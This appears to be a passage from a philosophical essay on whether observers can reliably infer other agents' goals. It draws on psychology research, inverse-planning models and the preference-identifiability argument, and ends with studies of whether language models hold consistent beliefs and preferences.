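People can tell what a group wants in general more easily than what each member wants. Epley describes experiments in which members of a group predicted how the others would rate them on traits such as intelligence and friendliness. Their predictions correlated 0.55 with the average rating they received, but the correlation fell to 0.13 when they had to say which members thought well of them. Similarly, a colleague could know that the bookkeeper's clients mostly want their money back without knowing which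 of them is pressing her to chase Ben.

### Lies and mistrust

Asking people about their goals works only if they answer honestly, and people are bad at judging whether someone has. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined results from 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or special equipment. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of truths and 47 per cent of lies.

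Deception experiments usually contain equal numbers of truths and lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data, taking this equal split into account. Suppose instead that only 100 of 1,000 statements are lies, and that people still recognise truths and lies at the rates Bond and DePaulo found. They would judge about 600 statements correctly, but 351 of the 398 statements they called lies would be true. Someone who believed every statement would be right 900 times but would detect none of the lies.

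Epley reports an experiment in which volunteers watched videos of people who lied or told the truth about whether they had HIV. The volunteers thought they had judged 70 per cent of the videos correctly, but the real figure was 52 per cent. Learning more about the person in the video made them more confident but not more accurate.

This seriously limits step 1, since hidden goals are often the most important. But the people in these experiments had to judge a statement by how it looked and sounded, whereas a colleague who suspects the bookkeeper is lying about where Ben's money went can ask the bank.

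Suspicion also leads people to misread one another. Ickes told Bye about a study in which married men watched a woman tell a therapist about problems in her marriage. Men who abused their wives tended to assume that women constantly have critical, rejecting thoughts about men. They were less accurate about what the woman was thinking when she became distressed. Epley and his colleagues ran a negotiation in which each participant represented a group of fishermen who depended on the same stock of cod. Participants who first considered what the others would think was fair became more distrustful and acted more selfishly. They already overestimated the others' greed, and considering the others' point of view made the effects of that mistake worse.

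### From intentions to behaviour

Someone who knows exactly what another person intends may still be unable to predict what they will do. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something. On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another) but changed behaviour by only 0.36.

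Newer work on exercise has similar results. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) combined 92 studies with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and exercising. If half of a group intended to exercise and half of the group did, that correlation would mean that about 70 per cent of those who intended to exercise did so, as did about 30 per cent of those who didn't intend to. Intentions therefore help predict whether people will exercise, but predictions based on intentions alone would often be wrong.

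Exercise is a hard test of how well intentions predict behaviour, because many people who intend to exercise find it difficult. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, note that intentions predict behaviour less well when the goal is harder to achieve. The bookkeeper's intention to post a letter this afternoon is probably a much better guide to what she will do than her intention to take up running.

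When someone doesn't act on an intention, it may be unclear whether an observer who attributed the goal to them was wrong. If the bookkeeper sincerely says she intends to run every morning but never does, a friend who expected her to run made a bad prediction but may have read her intention correctly. However, having a goal requires a tendency to bring it about, so the friend may still have been wrong to think running was one of her goals.

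### When people are wrong about themselves

Most of these studies treat what people say about themselves as the correct answer. Ickes's method has to do this, because nobody else can report what a person was thinking. But people can be wrong about themselves. If someone misreported one thought in five, even a perfect mindreader could lose up to a fifth of the available points. Such errors may partly explain why accuracy appears to have an upper limit of about 60 per cent.

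The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often don't know why they did something. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people give whatever reason seems plausible, much as an onlooker would. If so, the usual scoring can also be too generous. If a shopper said she chose a pair for its softness and a friend guessed the same, the friend's guess would be scored as correct even though both were wrong.

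People can even be wrong about what they chose. In 2005 Petter Johansson and his colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs, then asked people to explain why they had picked the face they had in fact rejected. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps immediately, and often gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

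Other researchers have repeated the finding, although the size of the effect varies. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants in Singapore noticed 17 per cent of the swaps at once. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people noticed, at the time or afterwards, 34 per cent of swaps when the faces were neutral and 18 per cent when they were sad. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, researchers altered participants' ratings, and people noticed 40 per cent of the changes. Identifying a person seems to leave a firmer memory. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people noticed 19 per cent of the swaps immediately and 61 per cent in total.

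Choice blindness doesn't show that people are generally ignorant of what they want. A preference between two strangers' faces is usually slight and has no consequences. In the Singapore experiment, once people had noticed one swap, they were more likely to notice later ones if they had felt sure of their choice. Their preferences also shifted for some minutes towards the faces they believed they had chosen, but the shift was gone days or weeks later. The bookkeeper would surely object if someone told her that she had spent the past month trying to get Carl to repay Ben.

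Eyal and colleagues defend self-reports on similar grounds. They accept that people can be wrong about their own mental processes, but argue that what people say about their conscious beliefs, feelings and attitudes is still the best predictor of their behaviour. Their argument seems right for goals a person has had for some time and thought about, but it is less convincing for the reasons behind a quick choice.

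What people say about their intentions can also be checked against their behaviour, and the two don't always match. Conner and Norman report that intentions and people's sense of control over what they do together explained 26 per cent of the variation in exercise when people reported their own activity, but only 12 per cent when researchers measured it objectively. Part of the apparent accuracy of self-reported intentions may therefore come from people describing their behaviour to fit those intentions.

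An interpretationist treats what someone says as one more piece of behaviour to interpret, while a realist thinks that both words and actions could misrepresent the inner state. Neither can therefore treat a match with self-report as proof that a reading is correct. For many goals, though, the choice of standard makes little difference. The bookkeeper says she wants Ben to pay, writes to him every week and stops when the money arrives, so every available test supports the same reading.

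### When wants conflict or change

Step 1 would be more useful to the rest of the argument if people could read disorderly thinkers as well as orderly ones. There is little direct evidence about this, because the studies above didn't compare how well observers read coherent and incoherent people. Research on intentions comes closest. Conner and Norman describe a set of seven studies in which intentions to exercise correlated 0.60 with behaviour when the intentions were stable over time (36 per cent of the variation in behaviour) and 0.27 when they changed (about 7 per cent).

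The same review found that intentions predict behaviour better when a person's attitudes, sense of what others expect, and sense of control are consistent with one another. Conflict with other goals weakened the link between intention and exercise in six of nine tests. *Does Intention Strength Moderate the Intention–Health Behavior Relationship for Covid-19 Protection Behaviors?* also found that stronger and more stable intentions predicted behaviour better, so the pattern is not limited to exercise.

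These studies concern how well people's own statements predict their behaviour. An observer might predict better by noticing that a friend always says she will start running in January and never does, but that prediction would rely more on her record than on her current intention. If she is torn, asking her will not reliably reveal what she will do.

Self-deception is harder still, and Dennett conceded that the intentional stance may give no clear verdict on it. Suppose the bookkeeper insists that she wants Ben to repay Carl but keeps finding excuses not to write to Ben. One colleague may conclude that she wants the money repaid but dreads an argument, while another may conclude that she never really wanted Ben to pay. If Dennett is right, there may be no fact about what she wants for either colleague to get wrong. That would excuse their disagreement, but the case would still not count as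 successful mindreading.

Lower accuracy when people's wants conflict doesn't show that systematic structure makes people readable, because coherence and systematicity are different things. A bookkeeper torn between getting Carl his money and sparing Ben's feelings can understand every rearrangement of both thoughts. Nothing about the conflict suggests that her wants lack reusable parts. The lower accuracy also doesn't support step 3, since the structure may have been there all along.

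### Which goals people read reliably

Step 1 is true of the aims of many ordinary actions, at least when the situation leaves few plausible alternatives. It is also true of many settled wants that people are willing to talk about, if someone asks. Without asking, even people who have lived together for years know each other's preferences only moderately well. Step 1 is false for passing thoughts, and for hidden goals when an observer has only the person's manner to go on. It is doubtful for intentions that are unstable or hard to carry out, because reading them correctly often leads to a wrong prediction.

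The bookkeeper's goal has most of the features that make goals easier to read. She has had it for weeks, her letters have Ben's name on them, and she has no reason to conceal it. Her colleague can also ask her who owes whom, and an answer such as "Ben has to repay Carl" makes the roles clear. However, none of these experiments tested whether observers confuse a relational goal with its reverse. The high scores for visible actions don't show that observers can tell the two apart, because chasing a debt from Ben to Carl can look much the same as chasing one from Carl to Ben. Nor can the colleague judge from her own certainty whether she has the roles the right way round.

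## What behaviour leaves open, and what systematic structure would add

The colleague can't rely on feeling certain when she judges whether the bookkeeper wants Ben to repay Carl or Carl to repay Ben, but she can use probability theory instead. With it, she can work out how much each action should count for one goal over the other, and what she has to assume before an action counts as evidence at all.

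### Goal inference as probability

It is often easier to say what someone would do if they had a certain goal than to say what goal lies behind something they did. Bayes' rule gets from the easier judgement to the harder one:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, how likely the goal was before the observer saw any actions. P(actions | goal) is how likely the actions would be if the agent had that goal. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two for each possible goal, then scales the results to add up to 1.

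To work out P(actions | goal), the observer needs a model of how the agent plans. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, use a planner that is only partly rational. It takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(*βv*), where *v* is how much the action is worth, given the goal. When *β* is zero, the planner chooses at random, and as *β* grows, it picks the best action more consistently.

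Suppose the bookkeeper can write to Ben or to Carl. Writing to the man she thinks should pay is worth 1 to her, and writing to the other is worth 0. If *β* is 1.39, she writes to the man she thinks should pay four times out of five, because e^1.39 is about 4. Her colleague starts by thinking the two goals equally likely, and then sees a letter to Ben.

| Goal | Prior | Chance of a letter to Ben | Product | After scaling |
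|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben repays Carl | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 80% |
| Carl repays Ben | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20% |

If the bookkeeper chose afresh each time, a second letter to Ben would raise the colleague's confidence from 80 to 94 per cent. But if she had begun 80 per cent sure that Carl should pay, the first letter would only bring her to even odds. She would learn nothing about the goal from seeing the bookkeeper look up the old loan, since that is equally likely with either goal.

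### Aliens in mazes

Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals in roughly this way. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot, described in the instructions as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze towards one of three marked places, A, B or C. The animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each destination was. A wall stood in the alien's way, sometimes with a gap in it. When the alien went round the wall even though the gap offered a shorter route to B, people thought B less likely, as the formula implies.

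In the second experiment, people saw a longer path and judged which place the alien was trying to reach at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw an alien reach the same place by up to four paths and predicted its route from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues compared the answers with three versions of inverse planning and with a simple rule that uses only the alien's latest step.

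| Model | Correlation, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, possibly with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In each experiment, the best version matched people's judgements very closely, although no single version was best in all of them. The simple rule did almost as well in the first two experiments, because most paths pointed clearly to one place. It went wrong mainly when the latest steps were ambiguous but the earlier ones weren't.

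These correlations are between the model's answers and people's answers, so they show how people infer goals but not whether people infer them correctly. If everyone made the same mistakes as the model, the correlations would be just as high. People also learned from the instructions much of what an observer normally has to work out, including that the dot was an agent and, in the first two experiments, which places it might be heading for.

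In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues extended the method to goals about other agents, such as helping someone up a hill or getting in their way. These goals are closer to the bookkeeper's goal, which is about what Ben does for Carl.

Baker and colleagues point out that infinitely many goals fit any behaviour. Someone who takes a slightly crooked route home might have wanted to pass every point on it. Their model gives complicated goals lower priors, so it infers a stop on the way only when the detour is large or keeps recurring. This preference for simple explanations works well here, but much less well when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

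### The anti-rational bookkeeper

The colleague assumed that *β* was 1.39, but we can't tell from the letter whether it is 1.39 or −1.39. If it were −1.39, the bookkeeper would write to the wrong man four times out of five, and the same letter to Ben would make it 80 per cent likely that she wanted Carl to pay.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how general this problem is. They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and all its biases. Even an observer who knew what the agent would do in every situation couldn't work out its reward function, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour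 from that reward function.

Among these planners, −*p* is especially awkward. It does with any reward what *p* would do with the negative of that reward. If *p* is perfectly rational, −*p* is perfectly anti-rational and always does whatever serves its reward worst. But with the reward −*R*, the two minus signs cancel, so −*p* behaves exactly as *p* does with *R*.

A rational bookkeeper who wants Ben to repay Carl behaves just like an anti-rational one who wants him not to. The anti-rational bookkeeper reminds Ben and looks up his new address because these are the worst things she could do for her goal. A bookkeeper who wants Carl to repay Ben, but mixes up the two men at every step, would also chase Ben for the money.

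These explanations seem absurd, but their complexity gives little reason to reject them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the planner and the reward, and two minus signs add almost nothing to that length. Some explanations that nobody would accept are simpler than the sensible one. For example, the bookkeeper might get a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. Specifying this takes little more than a description of her behaviour, whereas a sensible explanation also has to specify which of her actions were mistakes and how bad they were, which can take a lot of detail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account of what these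 people wanted would have to specify the size of the distortion for each product.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are complex. They restrict their result to programming languages they consider reasonable, because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character long. The point about minus signs needs much weaker assumptions. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't remove that ambiguity, because an agent can be anti-rational in all of them.

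A reader named Veedrac objected that this concerns descriptions on paper, and that a physical person who reliably worked against their own goals might still be more complicated than one who worked towards them. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replied that "Agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation, not a fact about the world, and that people find it natural because they all apply it to one another. Realists about inner states will reject that reply, but a mechanism that picks the action with the lowest score need not be more complicated than one that picks the highest. They therefore have to explain what else in a person makes a high score something wanted. Relief when Ben pays might be part of the answer.

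### When the agent is rational

Assuming that the agent is rational, or nearly so, rules out the anti-rational bookkeeper but doesn't single out one goal. According to a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), some changes to a reward function never affect behaviour. Suppose the bookkeeper enjoys having a stamped envelope on her desk and feels a loss when she posts it. If the gains and losses cancel after accounting for how much she discounts the future, she makes the same choices as someone with no feelings about envelopes.

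The same action can be rational under different combinations of beliefs and desires. In *Representational Scepticism*, Williams (2016) imagines that Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw and hits the near end so that the notes fly up and he can catch them. Presumably he wants to be rich and thinks the world is normal. But he might instead believe that things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and want to be rich only in a world like that. Hitting the seesaw is equally rational either way. Williams took the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, and found that a general version of the argument works on some theories of rational choice but not on others.

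Nobody who deals with Karl needs to worry about this, because both readings predict the same actions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give a case where the predictions come apart. An AI system chooses between two treatments, and observers know that it wants the best results for patients and that it has learned the effects of both treatments correctly. In their example, treatment A works for 40 per cent of patients and treatment B for 60 per cent. The system then has to treat people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two accounts of how the treatments work fit everything observed so far:

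| Account the system may have learned | A works, with the new drug | B works, with the new drug | What the system will choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second | 80% | 40% | A |

Observers can know what an agent wants, see everything it has done, and still be unable to predict what it will do next. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observers can sometimes rule out particular choices. This tends to be easier when the circumstances the agent now faces were common in the earlier data.

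Behaviour is also ambiguous when agents care about one another's rewards. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) finds that even an observer who knows how much each agent cares can't separate an agent's own wants from its concern for others, unless the observer sees the agents in several different groups. This suggests that the colleague would learn more by watching the bookkeeper deal with other clients than by watching more of her dealings with Ben and Carl.

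Observers also have to decide how finely to describe a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse heading for some cheese wants that piece, any cheese at all, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that nobody can measure objectively how goal-directed a system is. That goes further than the example supports, since an experimenter can replace the cheese with bread and see what the mouse does, though there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested.

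### Where the missing assumptions come from

People do read one another's preferences, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond favouring simple explanations and don't come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they include standards for what counts as approximately rational.

Lewis had proposed something similar in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). When several interpretations fit a person's behaviour equally well, he would choose the one that gives the person attitudes we would consider reasonable for someone who had lived that life. Nothing Karl has come across suggests that the normal world ends a few hundred miles away, so we shouldn't attribute that belief to him.

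A modest assumption can achieve a lot. *Normative assumptions: regret* explores what follows if people are always right about what they regret. Someone who avoids a sword and then says they wanted it would count as anti-rational. Someone whose choices keep matching what they say would most likely count as rational, because readings on which they aren't rational now take longer to describe. Under this assumption, we would believe the bookkeeper if she said she was sorry she hadn't written to Ben sooner. The assumption is sometimes false, and no amount of observation could establish it without other assumptions.

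*Humans interpreting humans* suggests where people get their normative assumptions. Natural selection gave people much the same machinery for judging one another, and, as Stich also thought, they judge others by comparison with themselves. If someone turns red, shouts at you and punches you, you will think they are angry, and so will they. Shared human drives also help people judge one another this way. *"Normative assumptions" need not be complex* points out that such an assumption can be fairly simple, partly because it only has to work on humans.

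Researchers who infer preferences by computer have to state their assumptions. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Where the reward is already known, as when a player wants to win a game, researchers can infer beliefs instead. The assumptions needn't be exactly right. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) simulated agents with five kinds of bias. Learning an agent's bias from data sometimes worked better than assuming it was rational, notably for agents that gave too much weight to the near future. But assuming perfect rationality could also work, probably because an agent that eventually reaches the best place reveals where that place is, even if it took a poor route.

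### Ella

Even sensible interpreters who share all these assumptions may reach different readings. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones both know a woman called Ella well and have each built up a picture of her beliefs and wants, such as her belief that she should get her queen out early at chess and her wish to talk about football on Mondays. Their pictures agree in outline but differ in places, and Brown and Jones bet on what Ella will do next.

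Suppose two observers each make 1,000 predictions about Ella and get 900 right. They might agree 900 times, and be right in 850 of those cases. In the other 100 cases they disagree, and each is right 50 times. If there is no pattern in who is right when they disagree, neither can use his mistakes in those cases to improve his picture of Ella.

In one of their disagreements, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett denies that her suicide would show that Brown understood her better, though it seems obvious that it would. Jones can attribute his mistake to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order steak or lobster. Jones's mistake was far more serious, but that doesn't show that his picture of her was less accurate overall.

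Dennett grants that the evidence would have favoured Brown in Ella's last seconds, and that enough detail might have revealed this earlier. But neither man was using that kind of detail. To get it, they would have had to stop interpreting Ella as a rational agent and start examining her workings. Dennett still thinks we can reject some interpretations. Someone who insisted that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil would need one far-fetched claim after another to defend that view. But he thinks there may be no deeper fact about whether Brown or Jones described her real beliefs.

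Fodor would say there is such a fact, and that it lies in Ella's head. Dennett doesn't refute him, because he only describes what could happen if Fodor is wrong. He also gives no actual example of two interpretations that predicted equally well for years, and he accepts that in many cases one would eventually predict better. But even if Fodor is right, a friend who had only the two track records would have no reason to trust Brown over Jones about the suicide.

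### 1,900 goals from 25 parts

Looking inside an agent can sometimes settle what its behaviour leaves open. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her cards are so good that she loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. If Alice were a program, we could check whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is high, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when the chance is low. This works only if the parts of the program represent what their labels suggest. We could also learn whether Alice wants to win or lose by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards.

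Systematic structure would also connect one goal with others. Suppose the bookkeeper deals with 20 people and five relations in which the roles differ, such as repaying, hiring and suing. There are 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose who acts and who is acted on, so there are 5 × 380 = 1,900 goals like wanting Ben to repay Carl. If she has a separate inner state for each goal, then when we find that she can have one, we learn nothing about the other 1,899. If she builds them from reusable parts, she needs only 25 parts, 20 for the people and five for the relations, and a way to mark who has which role.

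Ten goals about ten separate pairs of people could together use all 25 parts. An observer who saw her handle those ten properly would have good reason to expect she could handle the other 1,890. If she instead had a separate symbol for each person in each role, she would need 45 parts, and the observer would have to see at least 20 goals to cover them all.

Shared parts would also make some of the strange readings testable. One such reading is that the bookkeeper wants Carl to repay Ben but mixes up the two men. If she has a separate state for every goal, the confusion could be confined to this one debt, and nothing she does for other clients would be evidence against it. If she uses the same parts throughout, a confusion about Ben should affect the 190 goals that involve him, and a confusion about who pays whom should affect all 380 that involve repayment. Her colleague can test for the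 second confusion by asking her to collect a debt that Dana owes Eve and seeing whom she writes to. Systematic structure therefore limits how oddly an agent can behave from one case to the next, which is part of what a normative assumption does. When the structure is missing, a defender of step 3 would need something else to set that limit.

This doesn't rule out the anti-rational bookkeeper, who can have all 25 parts and combine them perfectly while working against every goal she has. Systematic structure even makes an agent harder to read in one respect, because it increases the number of goals an observer has to consider. Someone watching an animal with three fixed goals has three possibilities to consider, while the bookkeeper's colleague has 1,900. If all 1,900 were equally likely at the start, each would have a probability of about 0.05 per cent.

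Shared parts also don't show which goals the bookkeeper pursues. She might be able to represent all 1,900 and care about only three. Suppose a researcher could look inside her head and found the parts for Ben, repaying and Carl, joined in the right order. The bookkeeper might want Ben to repay Carl, fear that he will, or believe that he already has. To find out which, the researcher would have to see what that combination leads her to do.

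## Whether language models can be read as having beliefs and goals

An observer of a bookkeeping program built on a language model has plenty of evidence, because other software can log every letter the program drafts and every account it looks up. According to Step 5 of the argument, people can read the program's goals from this kind of evidence as reliably as they read a colleague's. Researchers have tried something similar on real models, with better results for beliefs than for goals.

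### The interpretationist's test

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from a criterion that the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman proposed in 2025. Under this criterion, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. For the bookkeeping program to want Ben to repay Carl, supposing that it does must let us predict whom it writes to, what it does when a letter comes back, and when it stops, not just that it behaves in a generally businesslike way. The criterion doesn't specify how good the predictions must be.

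Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use interpretationism to challenge a view they call bibliotechnism. On that view, a language model passes on what people have written, like a photocopier or a printing press, and even its new sentences get their meaning from human text. The view has difficulty explaining names that a model invents and goes on using. Suppose a model finds that Ben, Carl and Dana all owe one another money, and starts calling these debts "the March knot". Nobody had used that name for those debts before, so its reference can't come from an earlier author. The reference is easy to explain if the model intended to refer to the debts.

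*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* argues that new names are therefore evidence, for an interpretationist, that models have intentions. This seems a good reply to the comparison with photocopiers. But it supports only a modest intention, to talk about certain debts, and the program could have that intention without wanting anyone to pay them.

David Chalmers has said that language models plausibly have beliefs and desires if interpretationism is correct (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue without assuming interpretationism. As Millière and Buckner explain, they start from the fact that people quite literally say that models answer questions. They hold that answering a question requires beliefs and intentions, so our reasons for saying that a model answers are also reasons for saying that it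 has these states. The first step is weak because people can say such things naturally without their being literally true. People who watched Heider and Simmel's film also said quite naturally that the triangles were chasing each other.

### Knowing the board and wanting to win

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein split the question into whether models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think that models do represent the world and that the second question is still open.

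One of Millière and Buckner's main examples is a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A second program used the model's internal activity to work out whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The model also played just as well in a quarter of the game that the researchers had left out of its training. Millière and Buckner add that when researchers altered the activity corresponding to one square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board. However, later work suggested that the model relied on many separate and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb, so its representation of the board may be less orderly than it first appeared.

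The Othello model learned to make legal moves, which it could do without a goal of winning. Even a perfect representation of the board would not amount to that goal.

The best evidence of dispositions to act comes from agents that write software. They break a large task into parts, write code across several files, run tests and try again when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants to meet the user's specification and has beliefs about the code. Goldstein and Levinstein find this competence hard to dismiss but list several complications. The agent's goal comes from the user's instructions. The agent carries nothing over from one session to the next, so it doesn't build up beliefs over the years as a person does. And the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that current training produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, so an agent's apparent goals may be a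 mixture from several sources.

A goal doesn't seem any less real because it came from someone else's instructions. The human bookkeeper chases Ben because her employer told her to, and her colleague can still be right about what she wants. But anyone who has read the program's instructions already knows what it is supposed to do, so predicting its behaviour correctly shows little about how well they could detect a goal nobody gave it.

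Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability a more serious problem. If slightly rewording a request makes a model behave quite differently, its actions are hard to see as different means to one end. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might be a separate agent with its own goal, such as beating you at chess or writing you a poem. Or all the conversations might share a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, which leads to different behaviour when users want different things.

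The second reply has the same problem as Dennett's lectern, because an observer can describe almost any helpful answer afterwards as an attempt to please. It becomes more informative if it predicts something surprising, such as that the program will tell Carl his claim is strong and then tell Ben the same claim is weak. Even then, we could know that the program wants to please its user without knowing whether it is trying to get money from Ben or from Carl.

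Realists about inner states might expect to do better by looking inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein think the question is easier here because researchers have complete access to a model's workings. But *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that matching inner states to everyday psychological categories is too fragile without careful tests of behaviour.

### One number behind sixteen answers

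Smolin and Wilder tested whether one hidden degree of belief could account for a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas. In medicine, the unknown fact was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who the secret werewolves are, it was whether a certain player was a werewolf. In social science, it was whether one version of an experiment had produced a higher average result than another.

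Each model answered 16 prompts about each case. Three asked how likely the fact was, as a number, as a range or in words such as "somewhat likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for decisions under stated conditions, and Smolin and Wilder wrote them in matching sets.

| Act if the probability is at least | Equivalent bet: gain if true, against a loss of 1 if false | Equivalent cost of a missed case, relative to a false alarm |
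|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 times |
| 20% | 4 | 4 times |
| 10% | 9 | 9 times |
| 5% | 19 | 19 times |

Suppose a model accepts the bet that pays 9 if the patient is ill but declines the one that pays 4. If it is trying to maximise its expected winnings, it must think the probability of disease is between 10 and 20 per cent. We can then predict that it will screen the patient if the prompt sets a threshold of 10 per cent, and won't if the threshold is 20 per cent.

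Real answers are less tidy, so Smolin and Wilder allowed for some randomness. For each decision, they assumed that

log-odds of "yes" = *α* + *β* × log-odds of *z*

where *z* is the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, and the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). They estimated *α* and *β* separately for each prompt and required *β* to be positive, so that a stronger belief always made "yes" more likely. Some such restriction is necessary, because with complicated enough rules a single number could encode any behaviour at all.

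They tested nine models on cases they had not used to estimate these values. In one test, they worked out *z* from a model's three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions. In another, they used the decisions to predict the judgements. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation. The predictions were much worse for weak models, whose choices tended to move in the right direction as *z* rose, but only slightly and with a lot of noise. Adding a second hidden number, or allowing more flexible curves, made almost no difference to the predictions.

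The contrast may be even greater than in these results, because Smolin and Wilder left out cases where they couldn't interpret all 16 answers. GPT-5.6 Terra, their strongest model, gave usable answers in every case. An older model, Llama 3.1 70B, did so in only 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases.

The predictions also worked in new settings. Smolin and Wilder estimated their rules from two kinds of prompt, such as thresholds and costs, and used them to predict decisions in the third, bets. They also predicted decisions in one subject area from the other two, and then changed the prompt and the subject together. For the strongest models, the predictions still ranked decisions almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. They accounted for less of it when Smolin and Wilder predicted the Werewolf decisions from judgements of probability alone. Predictions for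 weak models lost much more accuracy in new settings. Weak models also tended to need a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet, although the payoffs were the same.

Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street had questioned whether anyone can measure how confident a model is, arguing that its reported confidence is unreliable because chance affects which words it produces. Smolin and Wilder found that for the best models, one reported probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. So asking a capable model works well for questions like these. For weak models, a reported probability was a much poorer guide.

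This is strong evidence that people can read some beliefs of capable models, at least in the sense that matters to an interpretationist. A realist can accept every result and still doubt that the model has a belief, because a system that recalculated the risk from the patient's details each time would also give consistent answers, without storing any opinion about the patient. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could say this.

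The experiment is much weaker evidence about goals. Every question concerned a yes-or-no fact, and most of the decision prompts told the model what to count as a gain or a loss. This is a sensible way to study beliefs, but the prompt usually supplied the desire. The plain decision comes closest to testing a desire, because a model that screens patients at a low probability of disease acts as if it minds missed cases more than needless tests. But the model makes that choice once, on request, and the experiment didn't test whether it would keep trying to get the patient screened if, for example, the clinic lost the form.

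The questions also didn't test whether a model keeps roles straight, because the social-science prompts asked whether the result was higher in condition A than in condition B, but not the reverse. Someone using the same method on the bookkeeping program could learn that it thinks Ben probably owes Carl money, but they would have to watch what it does next to learn whether it wants Ben to pay.

### Consistent rankings and changeable prices

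Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied preferences directly. They described 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They put each pair in both orders and repeated the questions. They then gave each outcome an average value *μ* and a spread *σ*, so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* was

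P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If these values predict choices that the researchers held back, the model's preferences fit a single ranking.

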